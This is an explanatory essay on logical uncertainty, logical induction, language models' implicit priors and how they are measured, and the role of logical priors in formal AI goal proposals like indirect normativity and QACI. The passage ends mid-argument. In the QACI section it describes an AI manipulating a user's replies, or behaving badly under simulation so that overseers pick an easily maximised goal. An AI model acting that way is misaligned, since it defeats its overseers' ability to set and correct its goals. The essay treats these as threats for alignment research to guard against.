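# What AI models believe about mathematical and program facts before computing them, and why it matters for their goals

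## Probability for facts that are settled but not yet computed

The 10^100th digit of π is a specific number from 0 to 9, but no one has the computing power to find out which. Someone betting on it would reasonably give each of the ten values a probability of one in ten. The digit isn't random, and the bettor is unsure only because the calculation is too long to do. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term *logical uncertainty* for uncertainty that comes from not having done a computation or found a proof. It applies to *logical facts*, which are statements whose truth follows from definitions and axioms alone, such as what a fixed program prints or whether it ever halts.

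People handle logical uncertainty all the time, for example when they wonder whether 10,403 is prime. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a blog post by Yuan (2016), points out that before any divisibility tests, a sensible guess for the probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, which is 11% for 10,403. Its digits rule out 2, 3 and 5 as divisors, which raises the probability to about 41%. Trying 101 then shows that 10,403 = 101 × 103, so the probability drops to zero. Each change came from reasoning alone, without new information about the outside world.

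A *logical prior* is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to logical facts before working on them. Language models have something similar, called an *implicit prior*. They behave as if some answers were more likely than others, but nobody wrote those probabilities down, and the pattern shows only in the models' outputs or internal states. This matters because an AI agent that cannot compute what follows from its goal or plan still has to act on some guess.

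### Why ordinary probability theory has no room for this

Ordinary probability theory deals with uncertainty about what has not been observed, which differs from uncertainty about what has not been computed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer running a known program. An observer may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss set the input. Looking at the coin removes that uncertainty, and Bayes' theorem describes how the observer should update. But the observer may also know the input and still be unsure of the output, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and the observer has not had time to compute it.

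The trouble starts with the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives three: no probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probabilities of two incompatible statements add up to the probability that one or the other holds. Suppose A implies B. Then B can hold together with A, which is just the case where A holds, or B can hold without A. The two cases exclude each other, so

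P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

Now let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B be "the 10^100th digit of π is 7", for a reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic. If the digit is 7, those axioms prove it, so A implies B and P(B) must be at least P(A), which is 1. If the digit is something else, the same argument gives the negation of B probability 1, so P(B) must be 0. In neither case can the reasoner assign B a probability of 1/10. A *coherent* reasoner, one whose probabilities obey the rules, is already certain of every theorem. Philosophers call this property *logical omniscience*, and complaints about it date back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

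A coherent reasoner can still be unsure about sentences that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute. As Yuan explains, a coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to those axioms amounts to a probability distribution over the mathematical structures that satisfy them. Such a sentence can be true in some of these structures and false in others, but the digits of π are the same in all of them, so the reasoner must be certain of those digits.

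The standard defence of the rules of probability is a betting argument. If a person's probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can offer them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together lose them money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker can build such a set of bets by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

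Garrabrant and colleagues credit three earlier proposals with relaxing the rule that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, so that it need not hold until someone has proved the implication. In 1967, Ian Hacking weakened the betting argument so that it holds people only to implications they know about, and they need not compute a remote digit of π when doing so would cost more than the prize. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, defined a prior over whole theories by drawing sentences at random, favoring short ones and skipping any that contradict those already drawn. A computer can approximate this prior. Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal belongs to a line of work that Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in which a limited reasoner spreads probability over assignments of true and false that look consistent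 so far, and discards an assignment once it finds a contradiction.

This still leaves open what probability to assign a statement before it is proved. Soares and Fallenstein found neither Demski's prior nor Christiano's fully satisfactory, and thought it unclear which properties a logical prior should have, or even could have. Their doubt was well founded, since Marcus Hutter and colleagues had proposed an attractive prior in 2013, and Will Sawin and Demski proved the same year that no algorithm can approximate it.

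### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the bookmaker and put a limit on how clever the bookmaker may be.

By day n, a *deductive process*, such as a theorem prover working through longer and longer proofs, has established a finite list of theorems. Each day, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language and has to buy and sell shares at that price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%.

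A *trader* is a program that reads the day's number and the history of prices and then issues orders. Its running time may grow only polynomially with the number of the day (like n² or n³, and not like 2ⁿ), which is the usual formal stand-in for "efficient". In one of the paper's examples the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 98 cents. The trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, and pays

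4 × 0.90 − 3 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.98 = $2.47.

Once the deductive process has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, these holdings are worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader is at least 53 cents ahead. A trader can also profit without knowing what a sentence means. If a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation 50 cents, one share of each costs 80 cents in total, and the pair is worth $1.

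Orders must vary continuously with prices because the market includes sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy this sentence whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, the market would have no price to settle at. If the order changes smoothly from buying to selling, the trader does nothing at some price in between.

It remains to say what counts as beating the market. Waiting for shares to pay out will not do, since the axioms never settle some sentences. So Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings, every day, in each *plausible world*, meaning each assignment of true and false that fits the theorems established so far. Write T₁, T₂ and so on for the trades of successive days, cash included, and W(…) for their value in world W. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

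{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

has a lower bound and no upper bound. Such a trader risks a limited sum and stands to win without limit. Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears the trader has a few dollars at stake. From then on it gains 50 cents every day.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of price lists that meets it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists for every deductive process and gave an algorithm for building one. The algorithm lists all efficient traders and merges them into one giant trader, capping each one's losses and giving less weight to those later in the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the giant trader's orders gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any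 world. The giant trader's total gains therefore never reach a dollar, so it does not exploit the market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the giant trader would too, so no efficient trader does.

As the days go to infinity, the price of every sentence converges. The limiting prices are coherent, with 1 for provable sentences, 0 for refutable ones and a value strictly in between for sentences that the axioms leave open. Suppose the market trades a sequence of claims that ever more remote digits of π are 7. If no efficient rule, even one that can consult the market's prices, picks out places where sevens are more or less common than one in ten, then the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 0.1. Each claim's price later goes to 0 or 1 as the computation of its digit finishes. There are also theorems about predicting results well before their proofs arrive.

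None of this determines the price of a given sentence on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Every price could be set to zero on day 23, for example, because a trader could win only a finite amount from that day's prices, and the criterion rules out only unlimited winnings. There is also no general way to compute how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a computable function gave, for each provable sentence and each margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. To find out whether a sentence is provable, one could then search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that is still too low after the day the function gave. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would decide provability for arithmetic and therefore solve the halting problem.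 Alan Turing showed that this is impossible.

The algorithm's early prices depend on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices, and whoever writes the program chooses that order. Two logical inductors working from the same axioms can therefore assign very different probabilities to a conjecture on day 1,000, or even day 1,000,000, and the criterion doesn't favor either one. Garrabrant and colleagues said that logical inductors were not meant for practical use. They offered the criterion as a partial solution, and repeated that description in the shorter *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

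### Where a language model's prior comes from

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It reads text in units called *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next.

Suppose a network has to continue the text "the 40,000th digit of π is", but it hasn't memorised the digit and can't compute it on the spot. Across many such sentences, each digit turns up about a tenth of the time. A network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. If it put 0.91 on the digit 7 and 0.01 on each of the others, its average loss would be about 4.15. Training therefore pushes the network towards giving each digit a probability of 0.1, even though nobody has programmed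 in a theory of logical uncertainty.

The same applies to code, since manuals, tutorials and logs often show a program next to its output. A standard network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot run a million-step program step by step before predicting the first character of the output. But it can learn regularities, such as that a sorting routine prints its list in order and that a loop in published code usually ends. When the network cannot work out the answer, it guesses from these regularities.

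This comes close to Garrabrant and colleagues' requirement that a good reasoner, lacking better information, give a claim a probability equal to the fraction of similar claims that are true. But which claims count as similar for a trained network depends on how it generalises, rather than on a definition someone chose. The penalty also scores predictions of what people write, which depends only partly on what is true. Textbooks contain far more theorems than falsehoods, and programmers seldom publish a script that hangs. Developers then train the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, which shifts the probabilities again, and the theorems about logical inductors do not cover the result.

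### Four ways to read a probability off a model

Nobody wrote the implicit prior down, so researchers have to measure it. They use four *readouts*, which are ways of getting a probability from a model. The claim that 10,403 is prime will illustrate all four, with invented figures.

The most direct method uses *token probabilities*. A researcher asks for a one-word answer and looks up the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. If these are 0.30 and 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, the researcher usually divides the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two, which gives 0.30 / 0.90, or 33%. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities, which companies do not always provide. It also measures the probability of the word "Yes", which may rise or fall with the phrasing of the question as well as with information about primes.

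It is simpler to ask the model for a percentage. Any chatbot can give a *stated number*, such as 20%, but that number is itself generated text. People prefer round numbers when they write down probabilities, and a model trained on their writing may well do the same.

A researcher can also ask the question 50 times, sampling the model's answers at random, and count the replies. If 14 are "yes", the *frequency over repeated samples* is 28%. When the model gives a *direct answer* each time, immediately and without written reasoning or tools, this frequency only re-estimates the token probabilities, with a sampling error of about six percentage points. The frequency is more informative when the model reasons in writing first, because each sample can take a different route, but it then reflects that reasoning as well as the prior.

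The fourth readout uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. The researcher runs the model on several thousand statements of the form "N is prime", records the activations, and trains the classifier to separate the true statements from the false ones. The probe might then give 10,403 a 45% probability of being prime. A probe can detect information that never appears in the model's written output. However, it can also detect something that only correlates with truth in the training statements, such as the last digit of N. Even a good probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

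So the figures for this one claim are 33%, 20%, 28% and 45%. Whether any of them should be called the model's probability depends partly on coherence tests, such as whether the figures for a claim and its negation add up to one.

### Scoring the probabilities

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. About 80% of the claims that a calibrated forecaster puts at 80% are true. Studies of language models report calibration alongside three numerical scores. The small example below illustrates the scores, using real truth values and invented forecasts.

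| Claim | Forecast | True? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,007 is prime | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 10,403 is prime | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 10,009 is prime | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 10,011 is prime | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Here it is 0.70 / 4 = 0.175. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

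*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. For example, with two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds three forecasts averaging 0.733, and two of the three claims are true, so the gap is 0.067. The lower bin holds a single forecast of 0.2 for a false claim, so the gap is 0.2. The ECE is ¾ × 0.067 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.10. The choice of bins matters a great deal when there are few forecasts. With a separate bin for each forecast, the same four forecasts give an ECE of 0.35.

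*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random success was scored above a random failure, with ties counting half. A success here is a true claim, while in other studies it is a question that the model answered correctly. The claims here form four pairs of one true and one false claim, and the true claim has the higher forecast in three of them. In the fourth, the true claim about 10,009 has a forecast of 0.6 and the false claim about 10,403 has 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

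A forecaster can do well on one score and poorly on another. Someone who says 50% to all four claims has an ECE of zero, because half of them are true, but an AUROC of 0.5, because identical forecasts do not separate true claims from false ones. Halving every forecast in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.75, since the order stays the same, but raises the two-bin ECE to 0.20 and the Brier score to 0.231. Calibration is also easy to fake. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a forecaster whose "80%" claims come true too rarely can correct the rate by also assigning 80% to claims that are certain to be true.

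The same paper illustrates a further difficulty with logical facts, using claims that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the claims in a cluster are true if one very remote digit of π is even, and all are false if it is odd. The right probability for each claim is 50%, but after the fourth cluster, 1,000 of the 1,111 claims have the same truth value, so either at least 90% of the claims are true or at most 10% are. A forecaster who correctly gave every claim 50% therefore looks badly calibrated. A test set of conjectures or programs can mislead in the same way if many of its items depend on one underlying fact.

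## The case that a logical prior decides how an agent pursues its goal

An AI agent may be unable to work out which action best meets its objective, even if a developer has specified that objective exactly. If the objective is a mathematical function that gives each action a score, every score is a logical fact, and some may take too long to compute. The agent has to act anyway, so it relies on the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores. Two agents with the same objective and the same observations can then behave differently because they started with different logical priors.

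### One objective, two choices

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A pays 1 if a sentence S is true and 0 if it is false. Action B pays 0.4 for certain. The axioms of arithmetic either prove S or refute it, but the shortest proof is too long for the agent to find before it has to choose. An agent that maximises its expected payoff values A at

P(S) × 1 + (1 − P(S)) × 0 = P(S),

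so it takes A if P(S) is above 0.4 and B if P(S) is below 0.4. An agent with P(S) = 0.3 takes B, and an agent with P(S) = 0.5 takes A. The two agents want the same thing, have seen the same evidence and have applied the same rule correctly. Someone who knew only their objective could not have predicted either choice.

Very small probabilities can matter just as much when the stakes are high. Suppose A now pays 10,000 if S is true and nothing otherwise, while B pays 1 for certain. An agent should take A if its P(S) is above one in 10,000. An agent with a P(S) of one in a thousand values A at 10 and takes it, while an agent with a P(S) of one in a million values A at 0.01 and takes B. Both agents consider S almost certainly false, and their probabilities differ by less than 0.001.

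A gap of that size is hard to detect. If a researcher samples 50 answers from each agent, both will probably answer "no" every time. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of getting a "yes" from the agent at one in a thousand. Accuracy scores barely differ either. If S is false, the squared errors are one millionth and one trillionth, both too small to notice in an average over a test set. The training penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer, is about 0.001 for the agent at one in a thousand and 0.000001 for the other, so training only weakly favours one of these probabilities over the other.

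### A goal defined by a long deliberation

Nobody is likely to give an AI a goal that depends on one sentence of arithmetic, but two proposals for safe goals have the same structure on a much larger scale. Both address the problem that no one knows how to write human values as a formula. One approach, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, is to describe a process that would discover the right values and tell the AI to follow whatever the process would conclude.

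In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) turned this into a precise definition. He thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, outlines how the definition works. It begins with a virtual human, specified as the simplest mathematical system that matches high-resolution data about a real person. He has a large amount of computing power and can make virtual copies of himself. After deliberating, he reports a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The AI's goal is to maximise that function. Because the deliberation is a mathematical object with no outside input, which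 function he reports is a logical fact, although no real computer could run the deliberation to the end.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post, compares this utility function to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. A reasoner can still estimate the total to within a tiny percentage using the 1/ln N rule, which implies that about one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers in the range is prime. But it can do no better than 50% at guessing whether the total is even or odd. Similarly, an AI might be confident that the virtual human would condemn pointless torture, but have little idea how he would weigh the interests of people alive now against those of people not yet born.

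So the AI has to assign probabilities to what the deliberation would conclude, even though it doesn't have to run it. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the virtual human's utility function would rate plan X at 1 and a 40% chance that it would rate X at 0. Plan Y would get 0.7 either way. The AI expects 0.6 from X, so it chooses Y, even though X is better according to the conclusion it thinks most likely. An AI that gave the first possibility 80% instead of 60% would choose X. Both AIs have the same goal, and its definition doesn't determine which probability they should use.

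Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, extended the idea from judging outcomes to judging actions, using two definitions:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

U requires a designer to decide what probabilities the AI should give to different worlds and what it means for an action to bring a world about, while U′ leaves those questions to the process of reflection as well. Christiano argued that as long as an AI is uncertain what the reflection would conclude, it will behave sensibly given that uncertainty. He also thought the reflection needs to be only as wise as the AI, because hidden advantages of an action can influence the AI only if it can anticipate that the reflection would approve of them.

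Nobody can delegate the AI's prior about what the reflection would conclude. The reflection might well arrive at the ideal probabilities for every question, but the AI doesn't have that result when it acts. It has to rely on its own probabilities for what the result would be, so it behaves sensibly only if those are reasonable.

### QACI

The second proposal is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". It comes from Orthogonal, an organisation that researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* sets out the mathematics, and Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* explains the reasoning behind the proposal.

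Before the AI runs, a person generates a very large random file on a computer and reads it. In reality the file will look random, and the person does nothing further. If the file had contained a question instead, the person would have thought about it for perhaps a week and saved an answer. The goal refers to the answer the person would have given.

To express this in pure mathematics, Leake and Persson treat possible universes as computations and give each starting state a weight. They look for pairs of programs that locate the file. One program in each pair extracts the file from a state of the universe, and the other rebuilds that state with a different file. A pair gets more weight if it is simple and fast, and if the rebuilt universe shares most of its past with the original. The formula replaces the random file with a request for a good way to score actions, then searches the resulting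 futures for the person's answer.

A week is too short to work out what an AI should do with the world, so the answer may itself ask for further intervals. The person can pass notes from one imaginary week to the next, or set up a network of weeks so that the work survives if something goes wrong in one of them. At the end there should be a function that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. If different hypotheses lead to different functions, the formula combines them. Leake and Persson suggest simple averaging as one way to do this. Without most of the detail, the goal is then

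Score(a) = Σ m(h) × u_h(a),

where h ranges over hypotheses about the universe and the location of the files, m(h) is the weight of a hypothesis, and u_h(a) is the average score that the answers under h give to action a. The AI takes this formula as input, returns one action and halts. Leake expects the action to be one that builds and launches a better AI.

The hypotheses cover everything the AI might be unsure of about the physical world, including the AI's own location in it. They do not cover logical facts, since Leake assigns logical uncertainty to the AI and keeps it out of the mathematics. The formula determines the weights m(h), so Score(a) is a single definite number for each action, and any doubt the AI has about that number is logical uncertainty. The AI can only maximise its own expectation of Score(a), which Leake and Persson describe as "making a high-expected-score guess".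 They specify the prior over universes in detail, but the formula contains no prior over logical facts.

Leake answers the worry that the formula is impossible to compute by pointing out that people make good guesses about impossible computations all the time. Nobody can simulate the universe from the Big Bang to find out what a friend is thinking about, but it's easy to judge that he is more likely to be thinking about his father than about the pope's uncle. An AI cleverer than people should guess at least as well, and it could also ask people for help. This is a good reply for questions close to everyday experience, but a weaker one for the outcome of a deliberation that runs through many imaginary weeks, because the real person's answer about what they would do in the first week becomes less useful for predicting each later week.

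Orthogonal divides the work into finding a goal that would lead an oracle with unlimited computing power to take desirable actions, and designing an AI with limited computing power that is good enough to take satisfactory ones. The two-action examples show how demanding the second task could be. An AI that is nearly right about almost every score can still choose badly if the stakes are high enough and it assigns a probability of one in a thousand where one in a million is right.

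QACI also depends on some logical facts staying unknown. To make the person's answers easy to recognise, the formula attaches to each one a signature, a string of 2^31 bits (about 268 megabytes) computed from the answer. Leake and Persson require the signature to be feasible for people to compute outside the AI but infeasible for the AI to compute by any method. They suggest using a calculation that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary computers. The programs that search for answers must also lack the computing resources to calculate the signature.

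### Whether the agent could influence the answer

An agent whose goal is to maximise a number has an incentive to change how that number is produced. Leake raises this objection against the simplest design, in which an AI asks a living user questions and acts on the replies. Such an AI could manipulate the user into giving whichever reply makes its task easiest. QACI guards against this by fixing the opening question, placing the interval before the AI's launch and defining the goal through a deterministic program that takes no input. The AI cannot alter the result because it is a mathematical fact, like a digit of π. Christiano's deliberation has the same protection if it also runs without input.

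The AI could still influence the choice of utility function indirectly. Before committing to one, the virtual humans might simulate the AI to see how it would behave under each candidate. Their choice would then depend on its behaviour. An AI that understood this could adopt a policy of behaving badly under every candidate except one that is easy to maximise, and the virtual humans might then choose that one. A designer can leave the AI out of the program at the start, but the virtual humans have enormous computing power and good reasons to test their work. They may therefore simulate the AI anyway, in which case the protection depends on their judgement.

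QACI also has to deal with other AIs. If someone launched an AI in one of the imagined futures, that AI could fill the future with files that look like the person's signed answers. Leake's formula therefore counts only the matching states closest in time to the question, in the hope that the person's own answer comes first. Leake lists the launch of a dangerous AI between the question and the answer as an unsolved problem.

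All of these protections apply to the deliberation's true output, but the AI acts on its estimate of that output. If the deliberation would give an action a score of 0 and the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the score is 1, making the deliberation tamper-proof doesn't correct the AI's mistake.

### How learning a theorem can look like a change of goal

So far the logical prior has mattered at a single moment of choice. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, describes a further difficulty that arises when an agent learns, called the problem of *thin logical priors*. The problem starts from a thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging*.

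Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. An agent that updates its beliefs and then chooses the best action will refuse. Before the toss, the same agent would want to rewrite itself so that it pays. An agent with a reason to replace its own way of making decisions is *reflectively unstable*. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a safe agent arguably needs reflective stability in some form.

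He attributes the instability to a change in the agent's goals. Every agent has to trade off outcomes in some possible worlds against outcomes in others, and he calls the weights it uses its *caring measure*. Before the toss, the agent cares about the heads world and the tails world equally. After seeing tails, it gives the heads world no weight. The earlier agent expects its later self to have these different goals, so it tries to constrain that later self's choices.

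Describing a change of belief as a change in caring may seem strange, but expected utility theory allows it. An agent ranks actions by

Σ P(w) × U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability of world w and U(a, w) is the value of action a in that world. Only the products matter. Take the agent with P(S) = 0.3 from the first example, and compare it with one that has P(S) = 0.5 but values every payoff at 0.6 times its face value if S is true and 1.4 times if S is false. The products of probability and multiplier are 0.3 and 0.7, exactly the weights used by the first agent. The two agents will make the same choice in every bet on S, so their bets cannot reveal whether they differ in what they believe or in what they value.

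A known remedy for the ordinary coin is to make the agent *updateless*, so that it uses a fixed prior to choose a complete policy, with an action for each possible observation. That prior still gives heads a probability of one half when the agent sees tails, so the agent pays, and this problem gives it no reason to rewrite itself.

In another version of the problem, a digit of π replaces the coin. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd, pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. An agent that has not computed the digit gives even and odd a 50% chance each and wants to be the kind of agent that pays. Its caring measure has to put weight on a world in which the digit is odd, even if that world is logically impossible. When the agent computes the digit and finds that it is even, the weight on odd disappears, so learning a theorem has the same effect as seeing the coin.

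*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) describes the conflict with two agents. A "stupid" agent that can't compute the outcome should agree to pay, while a "smart" agent, to which the outcome is as obvious as 1 = 1, should refuse. But if the stupid agent had to write the smart agent's program, it would write one that pays. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* attributes an equivalent problem to Wei Dai, in which a programmer must choose a decision algorithm before having the resources to compute the digit. The programmer probably wants an algorithm that pays even when shown a proof that the digit is even.

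### Doubts about the logical version

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that the logical version is not well defined. Suppose the digit is odd. Omega has to work out whether the agent would have paid if it had checked the digit and found it even. But an agent that checks an odd digit finds that it is odd, so there is no fact about what it would have done after finding it even. The problem makes sense if the agent never checks, because Omega can tell it that the digit is even.

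The objection has force against agents that check for themselves, but less against the programmer. The programmer only needs to decide what the algorithm should output when it receives a particular message or purported proof, and the algorithm has an output whether the message is true or false.

Another commenter, on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, asked whether a rational agent should still hand over $100 if Omega replaced the digit of π with the 10,000th positive integer, or just with 0. Paying because zero might have been odd seems absurd. Benson-Tilsen's account avoids this because it allows the prior to include some logical facts from the start. An agent that always knew 0 is even never cared about worlds in which it is odd, so no one can extract money from it that way, and it has no earlier self that would object. The problem arises only with facts the agent learns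 later. However, this makes the agent's conduct depend on which facts its designers happened to build in.

### What a thin prior would have to do

An updateless agent needs a prior that stays the same while it thinks. This is hard to arrange for logical facts, because an agent learns them by thinking. In a logical inductor, for example, when traders finish computing a remote digit of π, their orders move the market price of a claim about it. Benson-Tilsen points out that the prices then incorporate the digit without any explicit step of updating on it.

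Once a computation has returned 0, there is also no sensible way to work out from the market's current prices what they would have been if the result had been 1. An updateless agent needs that information to compare policies.

Benson-Tilsen therefore lists three requirements for a better prior. The agent should be able to compute it more precisely without absorbing new logical facts, that is, without starting to penalise worlds that violate them. The prior should also contain enough knowledge to predict the consequences of different policies, since a prior without that knowledge would be stable but useless. Finally, it should let the agent benefit from computations it runs later, because the world is too complicated to plan for in advance. These requirements conflict. A policy can specify what to do for each possible result of a computation, but to choose a good policy the agent needs a rough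 idea of what those results would imply, which itself takes computation.

In its simplest form, a thin prior is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of zeros and ones, where each position gives the truth value of one sentence. Benson-Tilsen also considers a more general form. For a list o of supposed results of computations, P[o](φ) is the agent's best guess at whether φ would be true if the computations came out as listed. If adding a result ψ to the list always satisfied

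P[o ∪ {ψ}](φ) = P[o](φ and ψ) / P[o](ψ),

this would amount to ordinary conditioning on one fixed prior. He doesn't require that, because supposing that a computation had come out differently may not be the same as learning that it did.

Benson-Tilsen contrasts a thin prior with a *small* one, an idea he attributes to Christiano. A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once. The agent uses these beliefs to choose which computations to run next, uses the results to choose what to do after that, and so on. Such an agent is probably stable, but in a somewhat trivial sense, because an analyst could conclude only that it does whatever seemed best at one early moment. With a thin prior, the analyst could hope to explain the agent's behaviour over time by its continuing beliefs. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior if it contained enough knowledge for the agent to learn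 from later computations and if the agent's designers understood it well.

Probability theory offers a partial model for what Benson-Tilsen is looking for. The standard way to represent information without adding any is to use the *maximum entropy* distribution, the most spread-out one that fits the information. A thin prior would do the same with the results of computations. Benson-Tilsen is not sure that a mathematical answer exists. He suggests that what would have happened if a computation had come out differently may be partly a matter of human judgement, in which case the choice of a good thin prior is too.

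### Whether this is only ordinary ignorance

A natural objection is that this has little to do with goals. The agents in the first example disagree about a fact, and both would choose A if they saw a proof of S, whereas agents with different goals would still disagree. *Superintelligence 21* compares an AI that is learning its values to a person who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what the friend needs. The person acts on a best guess and tries to find out more. On this view, the remedy for a poor logical prior is more thinking.

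The objection holds for facts that the agent can settle before it acts. For other facts, the prior also affects how much thinking the agent does. Suppose the agent can use some of its resources to compute whether S is true before choosing. It will then take A if S is true and B if S is false. The table shows the value of computing S, not counting the resources used.

| Payoffs | P(S) | Expected payoff if it acts at once | Expected payoff if it computes S first | Gain |
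|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if S, or a certain 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 1 if S, or a certain 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 if S, or a certain 1 | one in a thousand | 10 | 10.999 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 if S, or a certain 1 | one in a million | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

If running the computation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1, an agent that assigns S a probability of one in a thousand runs it, and an agent that assigns S one in a million doesn't. If S is true, the second agent gives up a payoff of 10,000 and never finds out. It could have learned that S was true by thinking longer, but under its prior the expected gain was too small to justify that. The agent also has to guess how long the computation will take, which is another logical fact.

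In Christiano's proposal and in QACI, the AI can narrow its uncertainty about the deliberation by thinking, but no feasible amount of thinking would eliminate it, so the AI will still have to act on probabilities. If its first action is to launch a more powerful successor, as Leake expects, there may be no opportunity to correct a bad guess.

Benson-Tilsen's problem is different because the learning itself causes the trouble, which does not happen with ordinary bets. Every gain in the table is positive, so an agent offered a free computation of S would always accept. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that will compute the digit and then refuse to pay can expect nothing, while one that commits itself to paying can expect $4,950. They differ because Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do in a case that may never arise. The problem of thin priors therefore matters mainly for agents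 whose behaviour others can predict. These could include an AI whose code other AIs can read, or one that virtual humans simulate before deciding what its goal should be.

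## The case that a neural network's prior is the wrong one to rely on

An AI built from a neural network gets its logical prior as a by-product of training. Christiano has argued that fitting a network to data in the usual way builds in the wrong prior, and that this makes AI less safe as well as less efficient. His argument is about how a network generalises from its training examples to new cases of any kind, so it covers predictions about theorems and programs, though he doesn't single out mathematics.

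Many rules fit any given set of examples, and the training method influences which one a network learns. The method may favour networks that have small weights, are easy to reach by small adjustments, or keep working while some of their units are off. Christiano thinks none of these preferences comes close to what a person would believe after studying the same examples. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, illustrates this with a network that learns dog breeds from photographs in which every husky stands on snow. The rule "if the bottom half is white, it's a husky" fits these photographs, and so does "a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog". People find the snow rule absurd even if they have never seen a husky, but a network may adopt it and then fail to recognise huskies on grass.

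A similar problem can arise with logical facts. Suppose developers train a network to predict whether programs halt. They label a program "halts" if it stops within a million steps and "never halts" if someone has proved that it runs forever, and they leave out the rest. The rules "this program halts" and "this program halts within a million steps" then give the same label to every training example. They give different labels to a program that stops after a billion steps, and nothing in the training data favors either rule.

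### Why a handicap that every AI shares could still matter

Christiano gives two reasons for rejecting the reply that bad generalisation need not favour dangerous AIs over safe ones. According to this reply, if all developers use neural networks, all their systems start with the same flawed prior.

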